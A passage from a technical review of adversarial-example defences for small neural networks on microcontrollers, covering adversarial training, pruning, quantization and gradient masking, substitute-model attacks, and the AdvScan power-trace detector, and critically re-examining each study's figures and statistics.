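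The large network leads by 11 points or more, but size is probably not the only reason. Pan and Yao note that the top models on public rankings increasingly also train on huge numbers of generated images. The smaller of the two distilled networks is about a fifth the size of the other, yet its robust accuracy is only 1.6 points lower.

Distillation may also add less than it appears to. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) lists a PGD-trained baseline at 40.85%, nearly twelve points below the distilled ResNet-18 in the table. But Pan and Yao's ResNet-18 reached 50.49% with weight averaging and no teacher, which reduces the gain from distillation to about two points. A more robust teacher doesn't guarantee a better student either. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, for example, classes the 63.38% network as a bad teacher.

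None of the networks in the table would fit in 1 MB of flash.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network dropped from 95.2% to 87.3% on clean inputs, and its accuracy under PGD was 45.8%. If PGD always fools an undefended network, the break-even formula from the section on the costs of progressive filtering shows that the training improves overall accuracy only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. For their MNIST network, which lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, this threshold is about 0.4%. A filter can have a lower threshold than the CIFAR-10 network, but usually only against attackers who don't know about the filter.

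### Pruning and distillation for IoT devices

In a 2025 conference paper, *Lightweight Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense*, Yadulla, Konda and colleagues try to shrink a robust network without losing its robustness. They start with a large adversarially trained network, remove some of its kernels (the small grids of weights that scan the image), and then distil a robust teacher network into the smaller network.

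To decide how much to cut from each layer, they attach an extra output to it and compare that output's probabilities, $Q_i$, with the network's final ones, $Q$. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they differ:

$$d_i = D_{KL}(Q_i \,\|\, Q), \qquad I_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}, \qquad P_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad N_i = P_i N$$

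Here $I_i$ is the layer's importance, $N$ is the total number of kernels to remove and $N_i$ is the layer's share. Layers with a low divergence lose the most. Yadulla and colleagues don't define $p_i$, but it has to fall as importance rises, and $p_i = 1 - I_i$ would work. With that choice, three layers with divergences of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 lose kernels as follows when $N = 100$:

| Layer | $d_i$ | $I_i$ | $p_i$ | Kernels removed |
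|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Late | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 45 |

The late layers usually lose the most kernels, because their outputs are closest to the final answer. The formulas don't determine which kernels to remove within a layer.

The distillation step first discards every training image that the teacher misclassifies, so that the student doesn't copy its mistakes. The student then trains on adversarial versions of the remaining images, with a loss that mixes the correct label and the teacher's probabilities:

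$$L = \alpha L_{CE} + (1-\alpha) L_{KD}$$

$L_{CE}$ measures the error against the label, $L_{KD}$ measures the disagreement with the teacher, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The filter is sensible but could discard a lot of data. Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network classified only 51% of clean test images correctly on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A teacher should do better on its own training images, but those it misclassifies are likely to be the hard ones that are most useful for training the student.

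Yadulla and colleagues call their pruning "NTK-guided", but none of their formulas computes a neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a network's outputs change as training adjusts its weights. The published procedure also has no attention step, although they call the distillation "attention-based".

The evaluation has similar gaps. The abstract reports experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the experiments in the paper use Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-1K. Yadulla and colleagues used AutoAttack with a budget of 4 levels out of 255 and ran the experiments on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. They plot robust accuracy against the number of arithmetic operations, and their curves lie above those of three other pruning methods. They give no figures for clean accuracy, compression ratio, memory or running time. They also say, without giving data, that attacks aimed at the pruning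 reduced accuracy only marginally.

The paper's plots go up to 300 million operations per image. That is 12 to 25 times the work of the small network in the section on fixed filters. The ratio is uncertain because that section counted multiplications, while the paper's total may also include additions. Giving each layer its own pruning rate may well be useful, but the paper offers little evidence that the resulting network would run on an IoT device.

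### Compressing first and fine-tuning afterwards

Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, reverse the order. They compress an ordinary network and then give it three epochs of adversarial training. They either prune whole filters with the smallest total weight, which saves computation on any chip, or quantise to 8 bits. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, apparently under PGD:

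| Original training | Compression | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pruned | 86.68 / 0.00 | 89.74 / 0.00 | 81.98 / 56.99 |
| Ordinary | 8-bit | 88.23 / 0.09 | 90.75 / 0.01 | 84.21 / 60.03 |
| Adversarial | Pruned | 74.95 / 35.31 | 89.31 / 3.26 | 83.18 / 57.13 |
| Adversarial | 8-bit | 85.64 / 58.08 | 90.75 / 3.98 | 84.31 / 57.23 |

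After three epochs of adversarial training, an ordinary trained network matched one trained adversarially from the start. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time from 118 minutes to about 14, and to about 10 for a compressed network. Most of the saving comes from running 3 epochs instead of 20, and it applies only when a trained ordinary network is already available.

Results were weaker under AutoAttack, which Thorsteinsson and colleagues used on their larger networks. An 8-bit WideResNet scored 20.77% on CIFAR-10 after adversarial fine-tuning, close to the 19.99% that the same architecture reached with full adversarial training. But Pan and Yao's much smaller ResNet-18 reached 50.49% under the same attack budget. The full training was therefore a weak baseline, probably because it lasted only 20 epochs with a basic optimiser. It is still unknown whether three epochs of fine-tuning could match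 a well-trained robust network.

### What the finished network can't adapt to

The budget is fixed once training ends. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well against smaller perturbations as against those used in training, but their accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply once the attack went slightly over the training budget. The network in Xu and colleagues' experiment, trained at a budget of 0.3, fell to 14.84% accuracy at 0.4.

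A different kind of perturbation may also fool the network. Changing every value in a 32×32 colour image by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of about 443. Turning one pixel from black to white gives almost the same L2 distance, 442, but an L∞ distance of 255, so training with an L∞ budget of 8 never includes such a change. Stickers also far exceed that budget. Defending against attacks that aim to slow a network down rather than fool it takes a different form of training, described in the section on gateways and servers.

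If a new attack appears, the manufacturer has to retrain the network and replace the weights on every device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list greater maintenance needs as a drawback of running models on devices, and the microcontroller survey they cite lists model updates as a route an attacker can use. Routine updates can also make a network less robust. In Thorsteinsson and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised the robust 8-bit network's clean accuracy by five points but cut its robust accuracy from 58.08% to 3.98%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would miss this loss.

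## Whether 8-bit arithmetic protects a network

Most microcontrollers need 8-bit networks anyway, so any protection from rounding to 8 bits would take no extra resources. But the rounding seems to hinder some attacks' search for adversarial inputs far more than it protects the network. Costa and Pinto found that under one attack, an 8-bit image classifier kept 82.3% accuracy, while the full-precision version fell to 6.1%. Other attacks brought the same 8-bit network below 10%.

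### Rounding the image

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which lie 1/255 apart on a 0–1 scale. This is what rounding does to three changes to a pixel at level 120:

| Change | Level before rounding | Level after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4/255 | 120.4 | 120 |
| 0.6/255 | 120.6 | 121 |
| 8/255 | 128 | 128 |

Rounding to 8 bits erases any change smaller than half a level (0.5/255, or about 0.002) but preserves changes of 8/255, the usual attack limit. This gives little protection in practice, because ordinary image files store only whole levels, so anyone who alters a file must change a pixel by at least one level. Smaller changes mostly occur in experiments, where the attack program works in floating point.

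They can have a large effect on published results, though. Costa and Pinto made adversarial examples on full-precision networks, rounded them, and gave them to 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same networks. The CIFAR-10 network was a small ResNet from MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark for small devices. Its clean accuracy was 88.3% at full precision and 87.5% at 8 bits. The average changes below follow from the total change they report per image, if pixel values run from 0 to 1:

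| Attack | Average change per value | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0.24 levels | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.27 levels | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 0.78 levels | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 1.11 levels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 2.76 levels | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |

DeepFool and the L2 attack look for the smallest change that works, so most of their changes are probably smaller than half a level and are lost in rounding. AutoAttack was allowed changes of up to about one level, which were large enough to remain after rounding.

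Rounding to 16 bits is far too fine to erase the adversarial changes, yet accuracy under DeepFool still rose from 6.6% to 46.1%. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two classes, so the slight shift in that boundary caused by rounding the network can put an input back on the correct side. The Square Attack also stops at its first success, which may be why its much larger changes transferred less well than AutoAttack's.

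### Rounding inside the network

The device also uses rounded numbers inside the network. Rounding the weights happens once and produces a slightly different network. Rounding the activations, which are the values that each layer passes to the next, happens again for every image. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured its effect with a normalised distance:

$$D(A, A') = \frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert_2}{\lVert A \rVert_2}$$

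Here $A$ and $A'$ are a layer's activations for the clean and the altered image. Rounding the first layer's activations to 3 bits reduced this distance for small perturbations but increased it once the perturbation budget exceeded 3 levels.

The distance also tends to grow from layer to layer. If each layer increased it by half, a distance of 3% in the image would reach 34% after six layers. By then, rounding often moves a value to a different level instead of back to the original one.

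Lin and colleagues saw the result in a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Going from full precision to 5 bits barely changed its clean accuracy (94.8% and 94.7%), but its accuracy under FGSM fell from 39.3% to 30.2%. At 4 bits it was 19.0%. Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \lVert W_l^{T} W_l - I \rVert^2$$

Here $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A matrix for which $W^TW = I$ preserves distances, so the penalty discourages layers from stretching the perturbation. With the penalty, the 5-bit network scored 51.8% and the full-precision network 49.1%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the penalty, and rounding to 5 bits adds less than three points. These figures are apparently all for FGSM, which is a weak test.

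An 8-bit network has eight times as many levels as a 5-bit one, so both the harm and the benefit of quantization should be much smaller on an ordinary microcontroller. Thorsteinsson and colleagues' ordinary 8-bit ResNet-18, from the previous section, had 0.09% accuracy under PGD.

### A search that finds nothing

The 82.3% comes from the Square Attack. It adds random square patches to an image and keeps a patch if the network's output probabilities show that the patch increased the error. Costa and Pinto gave it a budget of 0.015, just under 4 levels, and up to 1,000 tries. They ran it directly on each network, and they also transferred the examples it had found on the full-precision networks to the 8-bit ones:

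| Task | 8-bit, no attack | Full precision, direct | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Person detection | 91.0% | 37.6% | 86.0% | 67.7% |
| Coffee-plant disease | 97.0% | 59.4% | 78.7% | 59.9% |

An attacker who can query the target should do at least as well as one who can't. Here the transferred examples did much better with the same budget. The direct search could have used those examples too, but it missed most of them. AutoAttack's examples, with about a quarter of the budget, left the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network at 9.8%. The network's robust accuracy at the Square Attack's budget is therefore at most about 10%, and the 82.3% mainly reflects the search's failure to find adversarial examples.

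This is the pattern that gradient masking produces. The Square Attack computes no gradient, but it still relies on the network's output to show whether a small change helped. An 8-bit output has only 256 possible values, so probabilities move in steps of about 0.004. If a patch lowers the network's confidence from 0.9975 to 0.9969, both values round to the same output, and the attack discards a patch that was helping. Image rounding is a less likely cause, because the direct attack on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network moved the pixel values it changed by an average of four levels.

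The effect is easier to calculate for ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from the output probabilities by nudging one pixel value at a time:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + he_i) - f(x - he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is the size of the nudge and $e_i$ selects the input value to change. Suppose the true slope is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.001. The two outputs differ by 0.001, about a quarter of one output step. Roughly three times in four, they round to the same value and the estimated slope is zero. Otherwise they round to neighbouring values and the estimate is about 1.95, almost four times the true slope. If the network also rounds its input to 8 bits, a nudge this small disappears before it reaches the first layer.

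On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, ZOO changed no pixels and accuracy stayed at 87.5%, while the same attack cut the full-precision network's accuracy to 24.7%. Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients from small changes to the input and found that 70.20% of the entries were zero at full precision, 72.68% at 16 bits and 88.18% at 8 bits. Since most entries were zero even at full precision, the estimation method or the network itself must produce many zeros without rounding. But the share of nonzero entries, which an attacker could use, fell from about 30% at full precision to 12% at 8 bits.

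Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, traced the problem to the activations. Their 4-bit CIFAR-10 network, with both weights and activations rounded, kept 73% accuracy under ZOO but only 5% under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which computed gradients as if the rounding did nothing. When they rounded only the weights, accuracy under ZOO was zero.

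Masking can also come from overconfidence. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studied networks with 1-bit weights. Under PGD, one such ResNet-18 kept 27% accuracy, while the full-precision version kept none. The gradient depends on how far the predicted probability is from 1. If the raw scores for two classes are 20 and 0, that gap is about two billionths, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can follow a tiny gradient but not a zero one. Dividing both scores by 10 gives a probability of 0.88 and a usable gradient, without changing which class wins. With the scores rescaled this way, attacks succeeded almost every time.

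Costa and Pinto's second explanation for the 8-bit results is that lower precision moves images further from the boundary between classes. Their evidence includes the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. It reduced the accuracy of both versions of the CIFAR-10 network to under 8%, but needed an average L2 change of 1.38 at 8 bits and 0.19 at full precision. These distances only show where the attack stopped searching. Transferred examples from Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack had an average L2 change of 0.26 and left the 8-bit network with 5.6% accuracy, so for most images the boundary must be much closer than 1.38.

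They also report that the gradients of the full-precision and 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks are unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.00, where 1 means the same direction. This result is hard to reconcile with how well AutoAttack's examples transferred. The similarity was also 0.00 at 16 bits, where the weights should barely differ from the originals. A numerical problem in the measurement seems more likely than a real difference.

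A newer study found nearly identical gradients. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested networks that infer imagined movements from electrical brain signals. They simulated 8-bit arithmetic in a form that lets gradients pass through:

| Network | Precision | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 32-bit | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| ShallowConvNet | 32-bit | 57.73% | 42.39% |
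| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit | 57.60% | 42.08% |

The cosine similarity between the two precisions was 0.998 for EEGNet and 0.996 for ShallowConvNet. PGD examples made on the 32-bit EEGNet cut the 8-bit version's accuracy to 22.78%, almost exactly as far as a direct attack did. Rehman and Shafique also ran the networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, where predictions matched the simulation in 95–98% of cases. The 8-bit setting made ShallowConvNet 26% faster but more than doubled EEGNet's running time, probably because the board still ran part of that network at 32 bits and had to convert between formats.

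*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on edge devices, also warns that masking in quantised networks gives a false sense of security, and that transfer attacks often work better on quantised networks than on full-precision ones. Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 figures don't show this, but transfer attacks are still the right test even if they work no better on quantised networks. A manufacturer already has the full-precision original, so it can run AutoAttack on that and test the 8-bit version on the resulting adversarial inputs.

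### Attacking through a copy

An outside attacker usually lacks the original network but may be able to train a substitute. Huckelberry and colleagues did this using only the labels that the target returned for 50,000 images. They trained full-precision copies on these answers, made adversarial examples on the copies with FGSM and PGD, and gave those examples to the target. The budget was 8 levels, and they tested 1,000 images:

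| Target | Precision | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% | 47.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% | 44.6 points |
| Person detection | 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% | 12.7 points |
| Person detection | 32-bit | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 12.1 points |

Huckelberry and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. The attack lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points more on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network than on the 32-bit one, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 images. On person detection, PGD did slightly more damage at 32 bits. They also write that the CIFAR-10 examples transfer equally well to both precisions.

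The argument for a hardware-specific weakness rests on comparisons with other attacks. Attacking through a copy worked about equally well against the full-precision and 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks. It looks poor in the first case and excellent in the second because the Square Attack lowered accuracy by 82.2 points on the full-precision network and only 5.2 on the 8-bit one. The comparison is also unfair because the figures for the other attacks come from Costa and Pinto, who gave the L∞ version of the Square Attack less than half the copy attack's budget.

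The experiment shows that an attacker can avoid the masking without knowing the weights or seeing any probabilities. The Boundary Attack also needs only labels, and it lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 81 points. However, it needs thousands of queries for each image, while the copy needs 50,000 queries in total, however many images it is used to attack.

A copy of a network still helps an attacker much less than the original does. AutoAttack examples with changes of one level, made on the original full-precision network, reduced its 8-bit version's accuracy to 9.8%. PGD examples with changes of eight levels, made on a copy, reduced a similar network's accuracy only to 38.0%. The comparison is rough because the attacks and training differ, but it suggests that a manufacturer should keep the full-precision weights as secret as those on the device.

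The smaller effect on person detection is probably also due to the poor quality of the copies. They were only 70–72% accurate, compared with 85.6% for their 8-bit target. They agreed with the target on 79–82% of images, but guessing would produce agreement about half the time on a two-class task. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a network with only two classes has a simpler boundary that takes a larger change to cross, but AutoAttack examples from the original network reduced the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit person detector to 2.2% with changes of about one level.

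### Physical access and familiar images

The copying step assumes that the attacker can bypass the camera, feed images to the device and observe its decisions. This requires physical access for between half an hour and a few hours on the boards tested. An attacker can easily get that access to a mass-produced doorbell by buying one. Access is much harder to get for a custom sensor inside a factory, where someone would have to reach the device unnoticed or find another like it.

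The attacker also needs suitable images. Huckelberry and colleagues took their queries from the target's own training data, and the 50,000 queries for CIFAR-10 equal the entire training set. They argue that someone attacking a doorbell could use public pictures of people. That is plausible, but a manufacturer may have trained on private images from its own cameras, and the experiment doesn't show how much worse a copy made without those images would be.

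Their examples of possible harm include a sticker on a number plate that hides the car from parking-fee detectors, and a clothing pattern that defeats person detection. But like most work in this area, the experiment tested only digital changes, computed separately for each image and sent straight to the device.

One possible response is to make the network harder to copy. *DivQAT* (2025) trains the quantised network to resist copying and reports no loss of accuracy. To stop this attack, the defence would have to make the copies considerably worse, since copies that disagreed with the CIFAR-10 network on about one image in six were good enough for the attack to cut that network's accuracy by more than half.

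## Detecting attacks from a microcontroller's power use

A detector can measure the chip while it works, without changing the input as filters do or the network as adversarial training does. A processor's power use varies slightly with the numbers it handles, and attackers have long used this variation to recover secret keys from chips. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses it to recognise adversarial examples on a microcontroller. The method runs the network only once per input, whereas feature squeezing, which also detects attacks, runs it more than once.

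The assumed defender is a company that builds a licensed network into its product. The company receives only a compiled program, so it can't inspect the weights or retrain the network, but it owns the hardware and can measure the power supply. The attacker can send altered inputs and may know every weight, but can't touch the device.

### From a resistor to an alarm

A 10-ohm resistor in the supply line turns the chip's current into a voltage. If the chip draws 20 milliamps, the voltage across the resistor is 0.2 volts, and a 0.1-milliamp change in current changes that voltage by 1 millivolt. A converter samples the voltage 5,000 times while the network computes its last layer, producing a list of values called a trace.

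Individual traces are very noisy, and traces from clean and altered images look almost identical. A band-pass filter therefore keeps only the frequencies within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz, where every trace showed a peak. Paul and Zuzak attribute this peak to the chip's computation.

The detector then compares the filtered trace with a template, which is the filtered trace of one clean input. Each class has its own template, and the detector uses the one for the class that the network has just predicted. If an altered picture of a dog makes the network answer "cat", the detector checks whether the chip's power use looked like that for a real cat. It measures the similarity with the Pearson correlation:

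$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Here $a$ is the new trace and $b$ is the template. The result is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape and near 0 if they are unrelated. The overall strength of the trace does not affect the result.

The company records about 101 clean traces per class before deployment to learn how much $r$ normally varies. One becomes the template, and comparing the other 100 with it gives 100 benign similarity values. A t-test then calculates how improbable a new input's similarity would be for a clean input of that class. If the probability is below $10^{-5}$, the detector raises an alarm.

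### Results on two boards

Paul and Zuzak tested three small networks on two microcontrollers, an STM32F303RC and an STM32L562RE. They made adversarial examples with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, using ten strengths of each and three norms for Carlini–Wagner:

| Data | Network | Tests per board | Missed, STM32F303RC | Missed, STM32L562RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two convolutional layers and one dense layer | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
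| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Speech Commands | DS-CNN | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

The detector missed 40 attacks in 318,400 tests and raised no false alarms. These are extraordinary results for a resistor and a correlation.

It isn't clear whether every altered input fooled the network. The weakest FGSM setting changed each pixel by 0.01, a twenty-fifth of the change that Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool a network on most handwritten digits. If the tests included failed attacks, the detector flagged altered inputs that the network still classified correctly. But in a separate experiment, described below, it stopped flagging inputs once the alterations became too weak to fool the network. If the tests included only successful attacks, Paul and Zuzak must have found many digits that the network misclassified after a very weak attack.

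### What the t-test divides by

Paul and Zuzak print the standard formula for a one-sample t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - \mu_0}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of a sample, $\mu_0$ is the value to compare it with, $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the sample size. The formula divides by $\sqrt n$ because the average of many values varies less than a single value. AdvScan, however, has only one new value and needs to know whether it belongs with the 100 benign ones.

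Suppose the benign similarities have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02. With 100 benign values, a two-sided probability of $10^{-5}$ corresponds to a $t$ of about 4.66 in either direction. The choice of $n$ then decides which inputs the detector flags:

| New similarity | Distance from the mean | $t$ if $n = 100$ | $t$ if $n = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.5 standard deviations | 5 (flagged) | 0.5 (accepted) |
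| 0.88 | 1 standard deviation | −10 (flagged) | −1 (accepted) |
| 0.80 | 5 standard deviations | −50 (flagged) | −5 (flagged) |

With $n = 100$, the detector would flag every input whose similarity is more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the mean. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, it would flag about 64% of clean inputs, which is inconsistent with a result of no false alarms.

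The more likely reading is $n = 1$, which Paul and Zuzak use elsewhere for the single power measurement taken at run time. The divisor is then $s$, and an input has to lie 4.66 standard deviations from the mean to trigger an alarm. This reading is an inference from the printed formula and the results, because they don't show the calculation. The choice of $n$ matters to anyone rebuilding the detector, because a standard software routine given the 100 benign values will use $n = 100$. Strictly, the divisor for one new value should be $s\sqrt{1 + 1/100}$, because the benign mean is an estimate, but this differs from $s$ by only half a percent.

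Even with the right divisor, the $10^{-5}$ depends on the shape of the distribution far from its centre. Paul and Zuzak checked 100 values per class with the Shapiro–Wilk test and found no significant departure from a normal distribution, but 100 values are too few to show what happens once in 100,000 inputs.

Their earlier work gives a reason to measure the false-alarm rate instead of inferring it from the threshold. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) used power traces from the same model of chip to check whether someone had altered the network itself. They ran one fixed input several times and compared the similarities with benign ones, using a rank-based test. The nominal threshold was $10^{-5}$, which should almost never produce a false alarm by chance, whether a check uses three traces or five. With five traces per check there were no false alarms, but with three, 205 of 400 checks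 on unaltered networks raised one.

### From no false alarms to alarms per day

Paul and Zuzak don't report how many of the 318,400 tests used clean inputs, but the totals suggest an answer. There were 50 attack settings. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10 classes, and the keyword benchmark has 12. The totals for one board then fit exactly:

$$10 \times (100 + 50 \times 90) = 46{,}000, \qquad 12 \times (100 + 50 \times 110) = 67{,}200$$

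This would mean 100 clean inputs per class and, at each attack setting, ten altered inputs for every pairing of a true class with a wrong one. Across both boards, that makes 6,400 clean tests, or 2% of the total. The overall accuracy of 99.987% is therefore a very poor measure of false alarms, because a detector that flagged every input would have scored 98%.

With zero false alarms in 6,400 tests, the 95% upper bound on the true false-alarm rate is about 0.047%. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $N$ tests is $(1-f)^N$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/N$. Using $3/N$ as the upper bound is known as the rule of three. For one network on one board, with 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%.

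| Basis | False-alarm rate | Alarms a day at 1 image per second | At 30 images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nominal threshold | 0.001% | 0.9 | 26 |
| Upper bound from all 6,400 tests | 0.047% | 41 | 1,215 |
| Upper bound from 1,000 tests | 0.3% | 259 | 7,776 |

The true figures may be much lower than the bounds, but the published tests can't show whether they are. If a camera that takes one image a second faces one attack a day, up to 41 of every 42 alarms could be false. Ruling out more than one false alarm a day would take about 259,000 tests on clean images without an alarm. The camera would process that many images in three days, so a manufacturer could easily run this test.

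The rule of three also assumes that the clean tests resemble the inputs the device will receive. Networks sometimes misclassify clean images, and the detector then compares the trace with the template of the wrong class. If it detects mismatches between the computation and the predicted class, it should flag many of these errors. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 network misclassified about one clean image in eight. Paul and Zuzak saw no false alarms, possibly because they tested only clean images that the network classified correctly. If so, a deployed camera would probably raise more alarms, though some would be useful because the network's answer would be wrong.

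### Whether the signal comes from the attack

To explain why the method works, Paul and Zuzak compared clean images of the digit 0 with altered zeros that the network read as 6. The altered images produced a low output for 0 and a high output for 6. Paul and Zuzak measured how far each image's outputs were from the average for clean zeros, and found that images with unusual outputs also produced unusual power traces.

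This comparison leaves out clean sixes. A clean 6 would also have a low output for 0 and a high output for 6, so it would look just as unusual beside the average zero. AdvScan compares an altered zero with the template for 6, so the experiment needed to show that the altered zero's computation differs from a clean 6's.

The filter also reduces the trace to little more than a single smooth wave at 26.25 MHz. The external converter takes 105 million samples a second, so 5,000 samples last about 48 microseconds, and a filter only 20 kHz wide can't follow changes much faster than that. The correlation ignores the wave's strength, which leaves mostly small differences in timing. The wave's frequency is also exactly a quarter of the sampling rate, as it would be if the measuring equipment ran the chip's clock at that frequency. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak found the peak for the same model of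 chip at 225 kHz. The peak therefore seems to depend heavily on the measurement setup.

Small timing differences could come from the data, the temperature or the state of the equipment. If Paul and Zuzak measured the clean inputs in one batch and the altered ones in another, a slight drift between batches could separate the two groups almost perfectly. They don't describe the order of the measurements. A replication should measure clean and altered inputs in random order, which would settle the question with little extra work.

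*DetectX* (Moitra and Panda, 2021) simulated a chip that multiplies numbers by passing currents through a grid of memory cells. The total current in the first layer was slightly higher for adversarial inputs, but the ranges for clean and adversarial inputs overlapped too much for reliable detection, so Moitra and Panda had to retrain the network to separate them. Paul and Zuzak also found little difference in the early layers, which is why they chose the last layer for AdvScan.

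Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023), in *EMShepherd*, measured the electromagnetic signals of a programmable chip with a probe and an oscilloscope. For each part of the computation, they trained a network to predict the image's class from the signal. A second set of networks, one per class, learned which combinations of predictions were normal for clean images and flagged the rest. The training used only clean images. Paul and Zuzak show this correctly in their comparison table, but write elsewhere that it needed adversarial examples.

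On small greyscale pictures of clothing, EMShepherd detected 91% of PGD examples and 94% of Carlini–Wagner examples, averaged over the target classes, and falsely flagged 10% of clean images. At one clean image a second, that rate would produce 8,640 false alarms a day. EMShepherd did worst when the attack made the network classify an image as "shirt", "T-shirt" or, under PGD, "coat", classes that the network also confused on clean images. AdvScan shows no such weakness on CIFAR-10, which also has classes that are easy to confuse, such as cats and dogs.

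Ding and colleagues found most of the information in the convolutional layers. They left out the dense layers because several stretches of the signal from them contained no information about the class. AdvScan, by contrast, uses only the final dense layer. The hardware may explain part of the difference, because a microcontroller does a few operations at a time while a programmable chip does many in parallel, which blurs the signal. But it's surprising that a single correlation did so much better than a set of trained networks and laboratory equipment.

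### Which network takes 0.96 milliseconds

Paul and Zuzak measured 0.96 milliseconds for inference alone and about 1.65 milliseconds for AdvScan's processing. With the chip's own converter, a result takes about 2.6 milliseconds in all. An external converter can instead send the trace to a second microcontroller, which adds the time to transfer 10,000 bytes:

| Where the check runs | Link | Total time |
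|---|---|---|
| On the same chip | None | 2.6 ms |
| On a second chip | SPI, 8 Mbit/s | 12.6 ms |
| On a second chip | I²C, 400 kbit/s | 228 ms |
| On a second chip | UART, 115.2 kbit/s | 871 ms |

They calculated the transfer times from the speed of each link and didn't measure them.

They also don't say which of the three networks takes 0.96 milliseconds. It can't be a full run of the CIFAR-10 network, because 0.96 milliseconds is only about 190,000 clock cycles even at 200 MHz, and even the small network in the section on fixed filters needs about 12 million multiplications. The figure could be for the MNIST network, if that network is very small, or for only part of a computation.

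AdvScan's processing takes 1.65 milliseconds whatever the network, so it slows slower networks proportionally less. It nearly triples the time for a 0.96-millisecond network but adds less than 1% to one that takes 0.24 seconds, as a small ResNet did on the slowest board that Huckelberry and colleagues timed. Each class's template takes 10,000 bytes, so ten classes take 100,000 bytes, about a tenth of a typical 1 MB flash memory.

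A more basic problem with the on-chip version is that the converters built into these chips sample too slowly to capture the 26.25 MHz signal that the filter is meant to keep. Capturing a signal directly takes more than two samples per cycle, so their rate of about 5 million samples a second is only enough for signals up to about 2.6 MHz. A faster signal can show up in the samples at a false, lower frequency, but the filter would then have to be set to that frequency. At this rate, 5,000 samples also take nearly a millisecond, about as long as the whole inference, so they would cover far more than the last layer. The detection results therefore probably come from the external converter, and the on-chip version, with its delay of 2.6 milliseconds, may perform quite differently.

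Closed software also makes the last layer hard to find in the power trace. In the experiments, the program signalled when the layer started and finished. A company with only a compiled program couldn't add these signals and would have to recognise the layer from the shape of the trace. Paul and Zuzak point to existing methods for this but didn't test them.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

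Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knows the threshold and can see the detector's probabilities. The attacker starts with a strong perturbation and weakens it step by step until the alarm stops, then checks whether the network is still wrong. The network was never still wrong in 500 runs of each attack. By the rule of three, the attacker's success rate is below about 0.6% for each attack.

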